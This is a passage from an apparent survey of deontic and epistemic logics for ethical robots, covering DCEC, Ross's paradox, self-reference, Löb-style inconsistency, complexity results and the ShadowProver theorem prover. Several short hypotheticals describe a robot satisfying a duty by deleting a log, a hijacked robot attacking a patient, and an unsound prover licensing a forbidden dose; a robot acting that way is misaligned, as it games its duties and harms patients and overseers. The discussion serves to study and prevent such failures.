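Propositional modal logic can therefore define less than first-order logic over the same models, which reverses their order on the Rensselaer group's ray of increasing expressivity. The restriction to the same models matters because a first-order language for a ward usually refers only to patients, drugs, staff and events. Two wards could be alike tonight in all these respects, even though every acceptable world contains a report for one ward and not for the other. Every sentence of the ordinary first-order language would then have the same truth value for both wards, but "it ought to be that the robot reports" would be true for only one. Adding O therefore increases what this language can define, though it would make no difference to a language that already has worlds and the relation R.

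The group's ranking is easier to defend as a claim about direct statement. "The robot believes that it ought to report" takes two operators and a letter in modal logic, but the translation has two quantifiers, two relations and three variables for worlds:

∀v (Bel(w, v) → ∀z (Acc(v, z) → Report(z)))

A designer who wrote Acc(w, z) by mistake would get a well-formed formula with a different meaning. If at least one world is compatible with the robot's beliefs, the formula would be true exactly when the robot actually ought to report, whatever it believed. A designer cannot make this mistake in modal notation, because an O inside a belief operator always concerns the worlds acceptable relative to the believed world. Modal notation is convenient partly because it is less expressive. People who check hundreds of norms by hand may reasonably prefer a language in which they cannot write R(w, w)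 if it also prevents them from mixing up worlds.

### A reply without possible worlds

The standard translation starts from truth clauses, but the Rensselaer group's DCEC has only inference rules for its operators, so there are no shared models in which to compare definability.

One option for the critic is to give DCEC a possible-worlds semantics anyway. This looks promising for belief, because DCEC's agents believe everything they can prove from their beliefs, as agents do in possible-worlds models. These models can even represent a robot that believes everything because its beliefs are contradictory, by making no world compatible with its beliefs. But the critic would have to show that the models validate all of DCEC's rules and no inferences that DCEC lacks. This is likely to be difficult for obligation, because a possible-worlds operator allows inferences that DCEC's rules do not.

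The other response is to encode the rules instead of the meanings. A first-order theory can have names for DCEC's formulas and a predicate for "follows from these formulas by one of the rules", so ordinary first-order reasoning can find the same proofs. Govindarajulu and colleagues accept that this method is accurate and object only that it can be inefficient. Their charge of inconsistency is against the method used in the knife argument, which turns each operator into a predicate. By their own account, then, first-order logic can reproduce DCEC's reasoning. It does so indirectly, since the encoded theory expresses that "unit 7 believes that it ought to wait" can be proved, not that unit 7 believes this.

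The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, already does much of its reasoning in first-order logic. Before calling a first-order prover, it replaces each formula that begins with a modal operator with a single letter, a step the group calls "shadowing". In the knife case, K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) might become p and K(a, Killer(Moe)) might become q. The first-order prover then has p, ¬q and Moe = owner(knife), which are consistent because p and q contain no terms to which the identity could apply.

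If the first-order prover finds no proof, the program applies DCEC's rules to the original formulas, reasons inside each agent's knowledge and beliefs, and tries again. If the agent learns that Moe owns the knife, that identity becomes part of its knowledge, and the program can combine it with the premise about the knife's owner to conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer. In the program, the operator marks where substitution has to stop. The translation into worlds allows and blocks the same inferences in this case.

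### Ross's paradox

Any account of obligation that identifies a duty's content with a set of worlds treats logically equivalent sentences alike, whether it uses operators or quantifies over worlds directly. Some logicians doubt that "ought" works this way because of a puzzle Alf Ross published in 1941. If I ought to post a letter, SDL implies that I ought to post it or burn it, because posting it entails posting or burning it. Likewise, SDL implies that if a robot on the ward ought to file a report, it ought to file the report or delete the log.

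Many logicians see no harm in this. A robot that deletes the log satisfies the weaker duty but still violates the original one, and "post it or burn it" may sound wrong only because people normally use such sentences to offer a choice. This defence works if the robot always considers its duties together, but it is less reassuring if one module derives duties and passes them one at a time to a planner that looks for the easiest way to fulfil each.

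Rejecting SDL's consequence rule does not by itself avoid the result. Two weaker principles are enough to derive it:

1. The robot ought to file the report.
2. "The robot files the report" is logically equivalent to "the robot files the report, and it files the report or deletes the log".
3. If equivalents are interchangeable, the robot ought to do what the longer sentence describes.
4. If a duty to do two things implies a duty to do each of them, the robot ought to file the report or delete the log.

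Lokhorst's extended calculus has both principles, so it also yields Ross's conclusion. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion has to give up one of them.

Carmo and Jones's logic lets logically equivalent sentences replace each other. It represents each context as a set of worlds and specifies which sets of worlds are obligatory in it. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2020) lists several of the logic's conditions: the empty set is never obligatory, two sets that coincide within the context are either both obligatory or both not, and if two sets are obligatory, so is their overlap. None of these conditions extends an obligation from a set to a larger one, so they do not turn a duty to file into a duty to file or delete. But because logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same set, the logic cannot also split every joint duty into its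 parts without allowing that inference. One could therefore not infer from "the robot ought to check the label and give the drug" that it ought to check the label.

Sometimes that is an advantage. A robot may have a duty to give a sedative and watch the patient's breathing without having a duty to give the sedative whether or not anyone watches. But designers would need to decide which joint duties they can divide. Choosing the conditions also takes care, because Kjos-Hanssen finds that another of Carmo and Jones's conditions conflicts with the rest.

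### Truthmakers and hyperintensional duties

An "ought" operator is hyperintensional if replacing a sentence inside it with a logically equivalent one can change whether the whole is true. Truthmaker accounts, which Kit Fine has done much to develop, allow this by replacing whole worlds with smaller states. A state counts as making a sentence true only if every part of the state is relevant to the sentence. The robot's filing the report makes "the robot files the report" true, but its filing the report while the lights are on does not count, because the lights are irrelevant.

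These states can serve as ways of complying with a duty. On one version of the account, a duty to do A includes a duty to do B if two conditions hold:

- Every way of doing A contains a way of doing B.
- Every way of doing B is part of some way of doing A.

A duty to check the label and give the drug passes both tests for checking the label, so the joint duty still divides into separate duties. A duty to file the report fails the second test for "file the report or delete the log", because deleting the log satisfies the disjunction but is not part of filing the report. The derivation from two principles fails at its third step because the sentences, though logically equivalent, have different truthmakers. Filing the report and also deleting the log is one way to make the longer sentence true, and it is not part of merely filing the report.

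This gives a better result than SDL and keeps joint duties, but a designer has to specify which states comply with each norm. Software also has to handle the norms more carefully, because theorem provers commonly rewrite formulas in a standard form before searching for a proof. Inside a hyperintensional "ought", replacing a formula with a logically equivalent one could change the duty.

First-order logic can also express hyperintensional duties. The two conditions above quantify over states, and a first-order language can have states among its objects, just as it can have worlds. McCarthy's concepts offer another way, since two equivalent propositions can be different objects. An operator that depends only on a set of worlds cannot express these distinctions.

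DCEC avoids Ross's paradox largely by limiting what can be expressed or inferred about obligation. Because the 2017 grammar restricts what duties can require, a designer can't write Ross's conclusion unless "file or delete" is an action type. The 2019 paper describes a smaller calculus in which any formula can express a duty's content. Its three rules cover first-order reasoning, reasoning within beliefs, and the step from a believed duty to a goal. None of them derives a weaker duty from a stronger one, so a robot that believes it ought to file gets the goal "file" but not the goal "file or delete". But the rules also don't split a joint duty into separate ones. If unit 7 believes that it ought to check the label and give the drug, it gets one joint goal, and the designer has to state any separate duties.

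DCEC's obligations also have a condition, and the 2014 version has a rule that lets a designer replace this condition with an equivalent one. For example, a duty to call the supervisor if a patient has pain or fever is then also a duty to call if she has fever or pain. This is safe only if the equivalence is provable. If having the same truth value were enough, then on a Tuesday when Ann is in pain, a duty to give her a painkiller if she is in pain would become a duty to give her one if it is Tuesday.

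The 2017 paper's list of rules omits this one, so strictly the condition is hyperintensional too. The omission matters little in practice, because if unit 7 believes that Ann has fever or pain, it can prove that she has pain or fever. It therefore believes this too, and will form the intention to call under either wording of the norm.

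## Does a moral machine need self-reference?

"Self-reference" can mean two things. An agent can think about itself as itself, as unit 7 does in S3 when it knows that it itself gave the drug. This affects whether a robot can recognise a duty as its own. A norm can also refer to itself, as a handbook rule does if it reads "Staff must follow every rule in this handbook." Such a rule can make a set of norms contradictory, depending on how the logic represents "ought".

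### Thinking of oneself as oneself

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar through a supermarket, thinking that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, and then realised that he was that shopper. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord use this story in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* to explain de se belief. Both of Perry's thoughts were about the same man, but only "I am making a mess" would lead him to check his own trolley. Even the thought "John Perry is making a mess" would not be enough, because if he had lost his memory, he could believe it and keep looking for John Perry.

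DCEC* marks such beliefs with a star, a notation borrowed from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. With u for unit 7, S3 becomes:

K(u, t, happens(action(u\*, give), t′))

Without the star, the formula means only that unit 7 knows that unit 7 gave the drug.

The star is a function that takes an agent and returns a term of a special sort, Self. None of the published inference rules equates u\* with u, so a prover cannot swap them. Whatever unit 7 knows is true, so S3 implies happens(action(u\*, give), t′). But to conclude that *unit 7* gave the drug, an inspector needs a further axiom linking u\* to u.

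### The dumbing-pill experiment

In 2015 the Rensselaer group used DCEC* to have a robot pass a test devised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Bringsjord's *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness* (2010) says that purportedly only self-conscious agents can pass this test, and argues that logic-based AI could soon do so.

There are five pills, three harmless and two "dumbing", which make whoever takes them unable to speak. Three robots each get one pill without knowing which kind it is. A tester then asks which pill they received and accepts an answer only with a proof. In the experiment, Bringsjord and colleagues used three Nao humanoid robots, tapped sensors on their heads instead of giving them pills, and secretly muted two of them. The third robot, R3, went through these steps:

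1. It tried to prove that it knew it had not taken a dumbing pill, and failed because its premises did not settle which pill it had received.
2. It said "I don't know." The other two robots tried to say the same, but nobody could hear them.
3. It heard itself speak and added a new premise, that it knew that it itself had just said "I don't know".
4. It tried the proof again. All the robots knew that a robot cannot speak after taking a dumbing pill, so R3 could now prove that it had not taken one. It announced, "Sorry, I know now!"

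Floridi's original puzzle involves a human prisoner. The University at Buffalo's *Floridi (2005) quotes* (2009) reproduces his reasoning. The prisoner also relies on having seen the guard react to his voice.

The premise that R3 added looks like this, with I for the robot and S for "says":

K(I, t₄, happens(action(I\*, S(I\*, t₄, "I don't know")), t₄))

The proof is easy once the robot has this premise. The logic does not handle the harder task of recognising a voice as one's own. The prover had no perception operator, so the researchers used the "says" operator. In a simulated version of the test, R3's "speech" was text on a screen, and the software gave R3 the premise afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that hearing the words would show only that R3, or something that sounded just like it, had spoken. This matters when three robots of the same model are in one room.

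The experiment also provides little evidence that a robot needs the star. The statement that R3 had to prove was K(R3, t₄, ¬happens(action(R3, ingestDumbPill), t₂)), which refers to R3 by name. Deriving it from a premise about I\* requires a further premise that I\* is R3, which the published premises do not include. Replacing I and I\* with R3 throughout makes the proof work without that premise.

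The group made better use of the star in its earlier simulation of the mirror test. In it, a robot called Cogito sees a red splotch on the head of what looks like another robot. Under one axiom, if another agent copies the robot's movements twice, it is the robot's reflection. Under a second, if the reflection has a splotch, the robot believes that it itself has one, a belief written with I\*. Cogito then wipes its own forehead. These axioms explain how a robot could get from a belief about "that robot" to a belief about itself.

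The Christian Science Monitor's *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness* presented the Nao experiment as an attempt to show that such machines can be self-aware. Bringsjord does not think any of his robots are self-conscious. He believes real self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent, and that a mere machine cannot have this. He says some of his co-authors may disagree. The paper claims only that the robots have some of the logical structure of self-consciousness. If Bringsjord is right about machines, either this version of the test is easier than Floridi's or passing Floridi's test does not prove self-consciousness.

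### Other logics with a first person

The Rensselaer group's akrasia paper claims that no other computational logic can handle self-referential statements as DCEC* does. The paper on the Nao experiment says more cautiously that, "as far as we know", only DCEC* and its relatives can prove certain requirements philosophers have placed on the word "I". One requirement is that an agent's first-person belief that it has some property does not let anyone prove that a named individual has it.

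The broader claim is hard to defend, because *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (Lesperance and Levesque, 1990) had already presented a robot logic with the terms "self" and "now". Each formula in this logic is true or false at an index, which consists of a world, an agent and a time. An agent knows something if it is true at every index compatible with the agent's knowledge. Suppose unit 7 knows that unit 7 gave the drug but cannot tell whether it is unit 7 or unit 8. Two indices are compatible with its knowledge. They have the same world and time, but the agent is unit 7 in one and unit 8 in the other. "Unit 7 gave the drug" is true at both, but "self gave the drug" is true only at the first, so the robot knows the former statement but not the latter. The logic therefore captures the distinction in S3, using the kind of possible-worlds semantics that DCEC's designers reject.

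Lesperance and Levesque had a practical motive for studying self-reference. A robot can pick up an object if it knows where the object is relative to itself, even if it does not know the object's absolute position or its own. Earlier theories of action required robots to know who they were in some objective way, which Lesperance and Levesque argue is neither necessary nor sufficient. Their language has operators for knowledge, time and what is physically possible, but not for obligation.

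"Egocentric" logics, named with a term from the philosopher Arthur Prior, also describe agents instead of worlds. In such a logic, "gave the drug" is a complete formula that is true of some agents and false of others. In *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting*, Naumov (2023) studies two knowledge operators. One expresses knowledge about a particular person, whatever her name, and the other expresses knowledge about whoever has a certain name. He proves that neither operator can be defined using the other. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) gives a sound and complete logic for two similar ways of knowing that an agent exists.

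DCEC* still has the advantage of combining first-person belief with obligation, which a robot needs in order to believe that it itself ought to report. The formalisation of Gewirth's argument in higher-order logic (HOL) also combines obligation with the first person, using an obligation operator and contexts that determine who "I" is, but it has no belief operator.

### Self-sacrifice and blame

The group's best moral argument for the star concerns self-sacrifice. The doctrine of double effect forbids using harm as a means to a good end, so it would forbid a robot from throwing itself in front of a runaway trolley to stop it. Many people would admire such an act. Govindarajulu and colleagues therefore add an exception for cases where the agent knows that the harm affects only itself.

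The exception has to refer to the agent as itself. Suppose unit 7 does not know that it is unit 7 and thinks that pushing "unit 7" onto the track would stop the trolley. An exception written with names would let the robot push, although the robot believes that it is sacrificing someone else. An exception written with a starred term would not apply. But the small calculus in the same paper has no starred terms, so its prover cannot yet check this condition.

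Blame is a second reason for self-reference. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine someone who threatens to shoot you unless you steal a chocolate bar. They think the person making the threat is to blame, and that this judgement presupposes some form of self-consciousness. But an observer could reach the same judgement using only names. First-person reference seems more important when a robot has to accept or reject blame in a conversation and then change its own behaviour.

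In a more detailed example from Bello and colleagues, a virus infects a robot and makes it attack an injured comrade whenever it forms the intention to help. At first, the robot's theory implies that it intended both to help and to harm, which is absurd. The researchers then add a rule that the robot must check whether its actions come from its own first-person intentions. When the robot finds itself attacking someone without having intended to, it shuts down. This would be a useful safeguard, provided the virus cannot disable the check. But a separate monitor could find the same mismatch by comparing the intentions and actions recorded under the robot's name.

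An engineer might reply that a robot doesn't need the word "I" because its program already controls its own body. The article *Now* observes that AI researchers almost always build such words into the logical language, and argues that they should be handled instead in the connection between reasoning and action. If unit 7's program concludes "unit 7 ought to report", its controller can make unit 7 report without a first-person term.

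A rule that refers to a robot by name works as long as the name is right. Suppose a technician installs unit 8's settings in unit 7 by mistake, so that unit 7 must report only doses given by "unit 8". If unit 7 gives an unapproved dose and the log correctly names unit 7, the robot doesn't report it. A rule about doses that "I" gave would still apply, as long as the robot could detect through its sensors what it had done. Brody, Barham and colleagues (2016), in *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest how to provide this information. They base a robot's symbol for itself on an analogue of efference copy, the internal copy of a movement command that helps an animal distinguish its own movements from other changes.

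Another of the group's projects uses the first person less than its name suggests. In *Deontic Counteridenticals and the Design of Ethically Correct Intelligent Agents*, Bringsjord, Ghosh and Payne-Joyce want robots to learn from sentences such as "If you were N1, you would have given him medicine." In their demonstration, three simulated agents care for terminally ill patients. N1 believes that it must never kill, N2 accepts voluntary euthanasia, and N3 values self-preservation. N3 follows N1's example but not N2's, because its beliefs contradict N2's. The program only checks for contradictions, without representing N3 as N1, so an agent with no relevant beliefs could end up following anyone.

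### "Ought" as a predicate of sentences

The second kind of self-reference becomes possible when a language can talk about its own norms. Designers have good reasons to want this. They may, for example, want a rule that whatever the supervisor orders ought to be done. In an ordinary deontic logic, O goes in front of a sentence, so "∀x (Ordered(x) → Ox)" is not well formed if x stands for an order. One solution is to make "ought" a predicate that applies to the names of sentences. If ⌜p⌝ is the name of the sentence p, then Ought⌜p⌝ means "it ought to be that p", and the designer can write ∀x (Ordered(x) → Ought(x)).

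In the knife argument, such predicates can lead to a contradiction when one thing has two names. Richard Montague published a different problem in 1963, which arises even if everything has only one name.

Montague's result applies to theories that can describe their own syntax. Such a theory has a name for each of its sentences and can prove basic facts about substituting one expression into another. Logicians usually achieve this by numbering the sentences, and a weak theory of addition and multiplication is enough. By the diagonal lemma, for any formula F(x), there is then a sentence G for which the theory proves G ↔ F⌜G⌝. In effect, G is equivalent to the claim that G itself has the property F.

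Suppose such a theory has a predicate Nec for "necessarily true", with two principles:

- Whatever is necessary is true: Nec⌜p⌝ → p.
- If p is a theorem, so is Nec⌜p⌝.

Montague showed that the theory is then inconsistent. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to ¬Nec⌜G⌝. If G were necessary, it would be true by the first principle, and so not necessary. The theory therefore proves that G is not necessary. But that statement is equivalent to G, so G is a theorem, and by the second principle it is necessary.

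The proof does not work for obligation, because what ought to be true may not be.

### A contradiction for "ought"

Deontic logic has a similar problem that does not assume that obligations are met. It arises from axiom K, necessitation and an iteration principle, which says that whatever is obligatory is obligatorily obligatory:

Ought⌜p⌝ → Ought⌜Ought⌜p⌝⌝

Together, these imply a version of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved for provability in 1955. If the theory proves Ought⌜p⌝ → p for some sentence p, then it proves p itself. The proof goes as follows:

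1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L with L ↔ (Ought⌜L⌝ → p).
2. Necessitation gives Ought⌜L → (Ought⌜L⌝ → p)⌝.
3. Two uses of K give Ought⌜L⌝ → (Ought⌜Ought⌜L⌝⌝ → Ought⌜p⌝).
4. The iteration principle simplifies this to Ought⌜L⌝ → Ought⌜p⌝.
5. With the assumption that Ought⌜p⌝ → p, this gives Ought⌜L⌝ → p.
6. By line 1, line 5 is equivalent to L, so L is a theorem.
7. Necessitation gives Ought⌜L⌝.
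8. Lines 5 and 7 give p.

Now let p be a contradiction, ⊥. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, so Ought⌜⊥⌝ and Ought⌜¬⊥⌝ cannot both be true. Since ¬⊥ is a logical truth, necessitation gives Ought⌜¬⊥⌝, so Ought⌜⊥⌝ is false. The theory therefore proves Ought⌜⊥⌝ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥.

One could reject the iteration principle, which is not part of standard deontic logic (SDL). But the principle holds in some deontic logics, such as Horty's logic of action, where it is harmless because "ought" is an operator.

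A contradiction also follows if we replace the iteration principle with the principle that obligations ought to be met, Ought⌜Ought⌜p⌝ → p⌝, which many people would find plausible. Take a sentence G equivalent to ¬Ought⌜G⌝. If G were true whenever it was obligatory, it could not be obligatory, because G is true only when it is not obligatory. So K and necessitation imply that G ought not to be obligatory, Ought⌜¬Ought⌜G⌝⌝, which is equivalent to Ought⌜G⌝. Applying necessitation to Ought⌜G⌝ gives Ought⌜Ought⌜G⌝⌝, which contradicts Ought⌜¬Ought⌜G⌝⌝ by axiom D.

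With only K, D and necessitation, the predicate version of SDL is consistent. To show this, we can use an infinite sequence of worlds, numbered from 0, with the same arithmetic but different extensions for "ought". In world 0, nothing is obligatory. In every later world, the obligatory sentences are exactly those that are true in the previous world. K and D are true in every world after world 0, because the sentences true in a world are consistent and closed under logical consequence. If a theorem is true from some world onward, applying necessitation to it gives a theorem that may be true only from the next world onward. But a proof uses necessitation only finitely many times, so every theorem is true in all worlds from some point onward. No contradiction is true in any world, so the theory cannot prove one.

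Suppose we add to the theory the principle that if each number ought to have a given property, it ought to be that they all have it. This principle is also true on the upper rungs, so the theory remains consistent. But Vann McGee proved in 1985 that such a theory is ω-inconsistent. For some property, it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, but also that some number lacks it. The theory would therefore be an odd choice for reasoning about a numbered list of norms.

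Löb's original theorem also limits what a robot can prove about its own reasoning. Suppose unit 7 follows the Rensselaer group's 2006 rule and performs only actions it can prove permissible. If its designers want it to be able to prove that this method is reliable, they might add to its theory, for every action, the claim "if this theory proves that the action is permissible, then it is permissible." If the resulting theory can describe its own proofs, then by Löb's theorem it proves every action permissible. Designers can avoid this by proving the method reliable in a separate, stronger theory that the robot does not use.

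### Ways out

The simplest solution is to keep "ought" as an operator. The diagonal lemma applies to formulas with a variable for the name of a sentence, and O does not take names. The drawback is that designers cannot directly write norms about all norms. DCEC mostly takes this approach, but Bello and colleagues mention a related dialect that handles probability by numbering formulas, and Bringsjord and colleagues propose a related logic that quantifies over formulas. Neither feature necessarily causes a contradiction, but designers should check which principles their predicates satisfy. For example, "has probability 1" satisfies counterparts of K, D and necessitation. If it applied to all sentences, including those about probability, adding the iteration principle would make the theory inconsistent.

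HOL offers a second solution because it lets a designer quantify over propositions and apply O to them. It treats propositions as functions, not as names of sentences, so the diagonal lemma does not apply. But some surprising results remain. Suppose a notice requires that nothing it requires comes about. Prior showed that, in a simple logic with quantifiers over propositions, it follows that the notice also requires something else, which does come about. HOL includes this logic, so it cannot represent a notice with only the first requirement, even though a hospital could print one.

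A third approach combines an obligation operator with a restricted truth predicate. "Whatever the supervisor orders ought to be true" then becomes ∀x (Ordered(x) → O True(x)). An unrestricted truth predicate would lead to the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"). Following Alfred Tarski, a designer can avoid this by applying "true" only to sentences that do not themselves contain "true". This covers orders about patients and drugs, which are probably most of what a ward needs, and none of the five test sentences requires a norm about itself. An order about orders, such as "Make sure that all my orders are carried out", requires a second truth predicate.

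## What expressivity costs in computation

Restricting self-reference can keep a robot's theory consistent, but the robot still has to work out what the theory implies. In some of these logics, a program's search for an answer may never finish, while in others it always finishes but may take too long to help a patient.

### Decidability and complexity classes

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. Propositional validity is decidable, because a program can try every combination of truth values for the letters in a formula. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that first-order validity is undecidable. First-order logic has a complete proof system, so a program that generates all proofs one after another will eventually reach a proof of any valid formula. But if the formula is not valid, the program may run forever,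 and there is no general way to tell whether a proof is still to come.

Decidable problems differ in how fast the computation they require grows with the size of the input. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Judging 30 ingredients separately takes 30 judgements, but finding the best combination means comparing more than a billion salads, which would take about 34 years at one per second. Most computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

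The results below use these classes:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains those where every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. To show that a propositional formula is satisfiable, for example, it is enough to produce truth values that make it true.
- **co-NP** contains those where every "no" has such evidence. One row of a truth table can show that a formula is not valid.
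- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPTIME** contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and **NEXPTIME** those where a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in exponential time.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that NP-complete and co-NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved this.

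### Which problem the results measure

A formula is valid if it is true in every model, and satisfiable if it is true in at least one. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a program that can decide one property can also decide the other. Model checking is much easier than deciding either, because the program already has a model and only has to evaluate the formula in it. Rule application is a separate task, in which the program works out which conclusions follow from given rules and facts.

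*Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) shows that computational difficulty depends heavily on the choice of problem, even with only one norm. To check whether one run of a business process meets an obligation, a program can follow the run. Proving that every possible run meets it is co-NP-complete. The proof constructs a process with a two-way branch for each letter of a propositional formula, so that the runs cover every combination of truth values. If the obligation is to make the formula true, all the runs comply only if the formula is a tautology. A night shift with 30 yes-or-no decisions has over a billion possible runs.

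For dyadic obligation, Ciabattoni and colleagues showed that validity in system E is in co-NP. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, proved that validity is co-NP-complete for all four of Åqvist's logics. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) studies the complexity of satisfiability for logics of agency. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) concerns rule application in defeasible logic, chosen because it is "very efficient".

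| Logic | Problem | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic modal logic | Model checking | Linear time | Stenseke |
| SDL | Validity | PSPACE-complete | Follows from the result for K in Stenseke |
| Åqvist's dyadic logics | Validity | co-NP-complete | Rozplokhas |
| STIT, one agent | Satisfiability | NP-complete | *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* |
| STIT, two or more individual agents | Satisfiability | NEXPTIME-complete | *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* |
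| STIT with groups | Satisfiability | Undecidable for a fragment used in deontic STIT | Stenseke |
| Input/output logic, out₁ to out₄ | Whether a set of norms yields a given output | co-NP-complete | *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* |
| Propositional defeasible deontic logic | Rule application | Tractable | Stenseke |
| First-order logic | Validity | Undecidable | Stenseke |
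| Quantified modal logic | Validity | Undecidable | Contains first-order logic |
| HOL | Validity | Undecidable | Benzmüller and colleagues |

Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that validity is PSPACE-complete for the modal logics K, T and S4. The same holds for SDL, which is K with axiom D added, because formulas of K and SDL have short translations into each other. A program for K can test an SDL formula if one adds the premise that every reachable world has an acceptable world. Testing a K formula with a program for SDL requires adding a propositional letter that means "this world counts" and restricting each operator to worlds that count.

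### Expressive power and cost can come apart

Checking validity takes less computation in System E than in SDL, even though E can define more over ranked models. SDL allows each world to have its own set of acceptable worlds, so a formula with many nested O's may need a model that branches at every level and grows exponentially. System E has a single ranking for all worlds, so nested obligations don't require this branching. Ciabattoni and colleagues show that every satisfiable formula of E has a model of polynomial size, so any formula that is not valid has a countermodel of polynomial size. A designer who never nests O in SDL also avoids the exponential growth, because a countermodel then needs only the current world and an acceptable world for each obligation that fails.

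In STIT logic, most of the computational difficulty comes from having a second agent. Every combination of the agents' choices has to be possible, so a moment with two robots is like a grid, with one robot's choices as rows and the other's as columns. The grid can be very large. According to *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013), a satisfiable formula of length m has a model with at most 2ᵐ worlds, which guarantees only that an exhaustive search will end. These results are for agency alone, and adding "ought" will not make the problem easier. A real robot has a limited number of actions, though, and *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) develops proof methods for STIT logics that can cap each agent's choices.

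*Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* reduces each question in input/output logic to a single propositional formula of polynomial size. This is encouraging in practice because engineers can give the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values satisfying it. Rozplokhas's constructions allow a similar encoding for Åqvist's logics. But the ward's version of S1 needed input/output logic with constraints, where a program has to search through sets of norms and test each for consistency. Stenseke reports that decision problems for input/output logic reach the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains problems that combine one hard search with another in this way.

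Operators for knowledge also add computational complexity. In the usual propositional logics, validity remains PSPACE-complete with several agents but becomes EXPTIME-complete with common knowledge, which DCEC also has. These results do not transfer directly to DCEC, because it defines its operators by rules instead of possible worlds. Its quantifiers are a bigger problem, because they bring in the undecidability of first-order logic.

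A hospital with a fixed list of patients and drugs can avoid this by replacing each quantified rule with all its instances, as answer-set programs do. The resulting rules are propositional, but there may be many of them. If the list has 200 entries, a rule that relates any three has 8 million instances.

### How ShadowProver finds a proof

The Rensselaer group accepts undecidability and tries to make proof search efficient. RAIR Lab's web page *ShadowProver* and the 2019 paper by Govindarajulu and colleagues describe the group's theorem prover. It replaces modal formulas with letters, called their "shadows", and then calls SNARK, an existing first-order prover. If SNARK fails, the program applies the modal rules and tries again, until it finds a proof or the rules yield nothing new.

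The 2019 paper includes a two-premise example. John believes that he is happy, and he believes that he is smiling. The goal is to prove that he believes that he is happy and smiling:

- Premise 1: B(john, happy), with shadow p
- Premise 2: B(john, smiling), with shadow q
- Goal: B(john, happy ∧ smiling), with shadow r

In the first round, SNARK has to prove r from p and q. It can't, because the three letters are unrelated. ShadowProver then examines the contents of John's beliefs, where "happy" and "smiling" are ordinary formulas that together imply "happy ∧ smiling", so it adds B(john, happy ∧ smiling) to the premises. In the second round, SNARK has to prove r from p, q and r, which is trivial.

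The group's full calculus permits the step inside John's beliefs, because its agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs. The smaller calculus in the same paper does not seem to permit it, because its rule for belief is resolution. Resolution combines two formulas only when part of one contradicts part of the other, and "happy" does not contradict "smiling".

The modal part of the search can be slow. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) applies the same method to a dinner guest, Robert, who draws conclusions about his drink and his host. The proof about the drink uses only first-order logic and apparently took about 0.1 milliseconds. The proofs about the host, which include "Robert believes that his host believes Robert believes that his host is wealthy", took about 0.9 seconds. Govindarajulu and colleagues want their prover to find the most ethical action in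 a situation as well as check a proposed one. Finding the most ethical action could require a separate search for every option.

### Is ShadowProver sound and complete?

A prover is sound if everything it proves follows by the rules of the logic, and complete if it can prove everything that follows. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues left proofs of both properties for their DCEC prover to future work. They also had no benchmarks, because there were no similar DCEC systems to compare it with.

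No proof seems to have appeared since. *Learning Ex Nihilo* has a theorem that any inference by mechanically checkable rules has a counterpart in first-order logic. This follows because first-order logic can simulate any computer program, but it does not show that ShadowProver finds the right inferences. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024) still uses ShadowProver for deduction. *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023) introduces a related program for uncertain beliefs. Its abstract mentions an algorithm and demonstrations but no proof of soundness or completeness. The web page for *Eminence Prover*, a newer program that also uses shadowing, contains no such claim either.

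Quantifiers show why a proof would be useful. "There is a patient whom unit 7 believes to be allergic" and "Unit 7 believes of every patient that they are allergic" differ only in the quantifier in front of the belief:

- ∃x B(u, t, allergic(x))
- ∀x B(u, t, allergic(x))

Taken literally, the lab's description gives the belief the same shadow, p, in both formulas, so they become ∃x p and ∀x p. Since p contains no x, both formulas are equivalent to p, and SNARK could derive the second from the first. It could then prove that the robot believes everyone to be allergic from its belief that one patient is. The actual program may prevent this, for instance by using a predicate p(x) instead of a letter, but the description does not mention such cases, and a soundness proof would have to cover them.

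For a robot that acts only on proofs, an unsound prover is more dangerous than an incomplete one. An unsound prover might "prove" that a forbidden dose is permissible, while an incomplete one would sometimes fail to prove that a permissible dose is.

### Experimenting with an undecidable logic

Benzmüller and colleagues also accept undecidability in LogiKEy, and argue that it "often does not hinder efficient experimentation". They admit that their choice of HOL looks paradoxical, because artificial intelligence researchers have usually built specialised, efficient languages for representing knowledge. But combining and comparing deontic logics requires a language expressive enough to contain them all.

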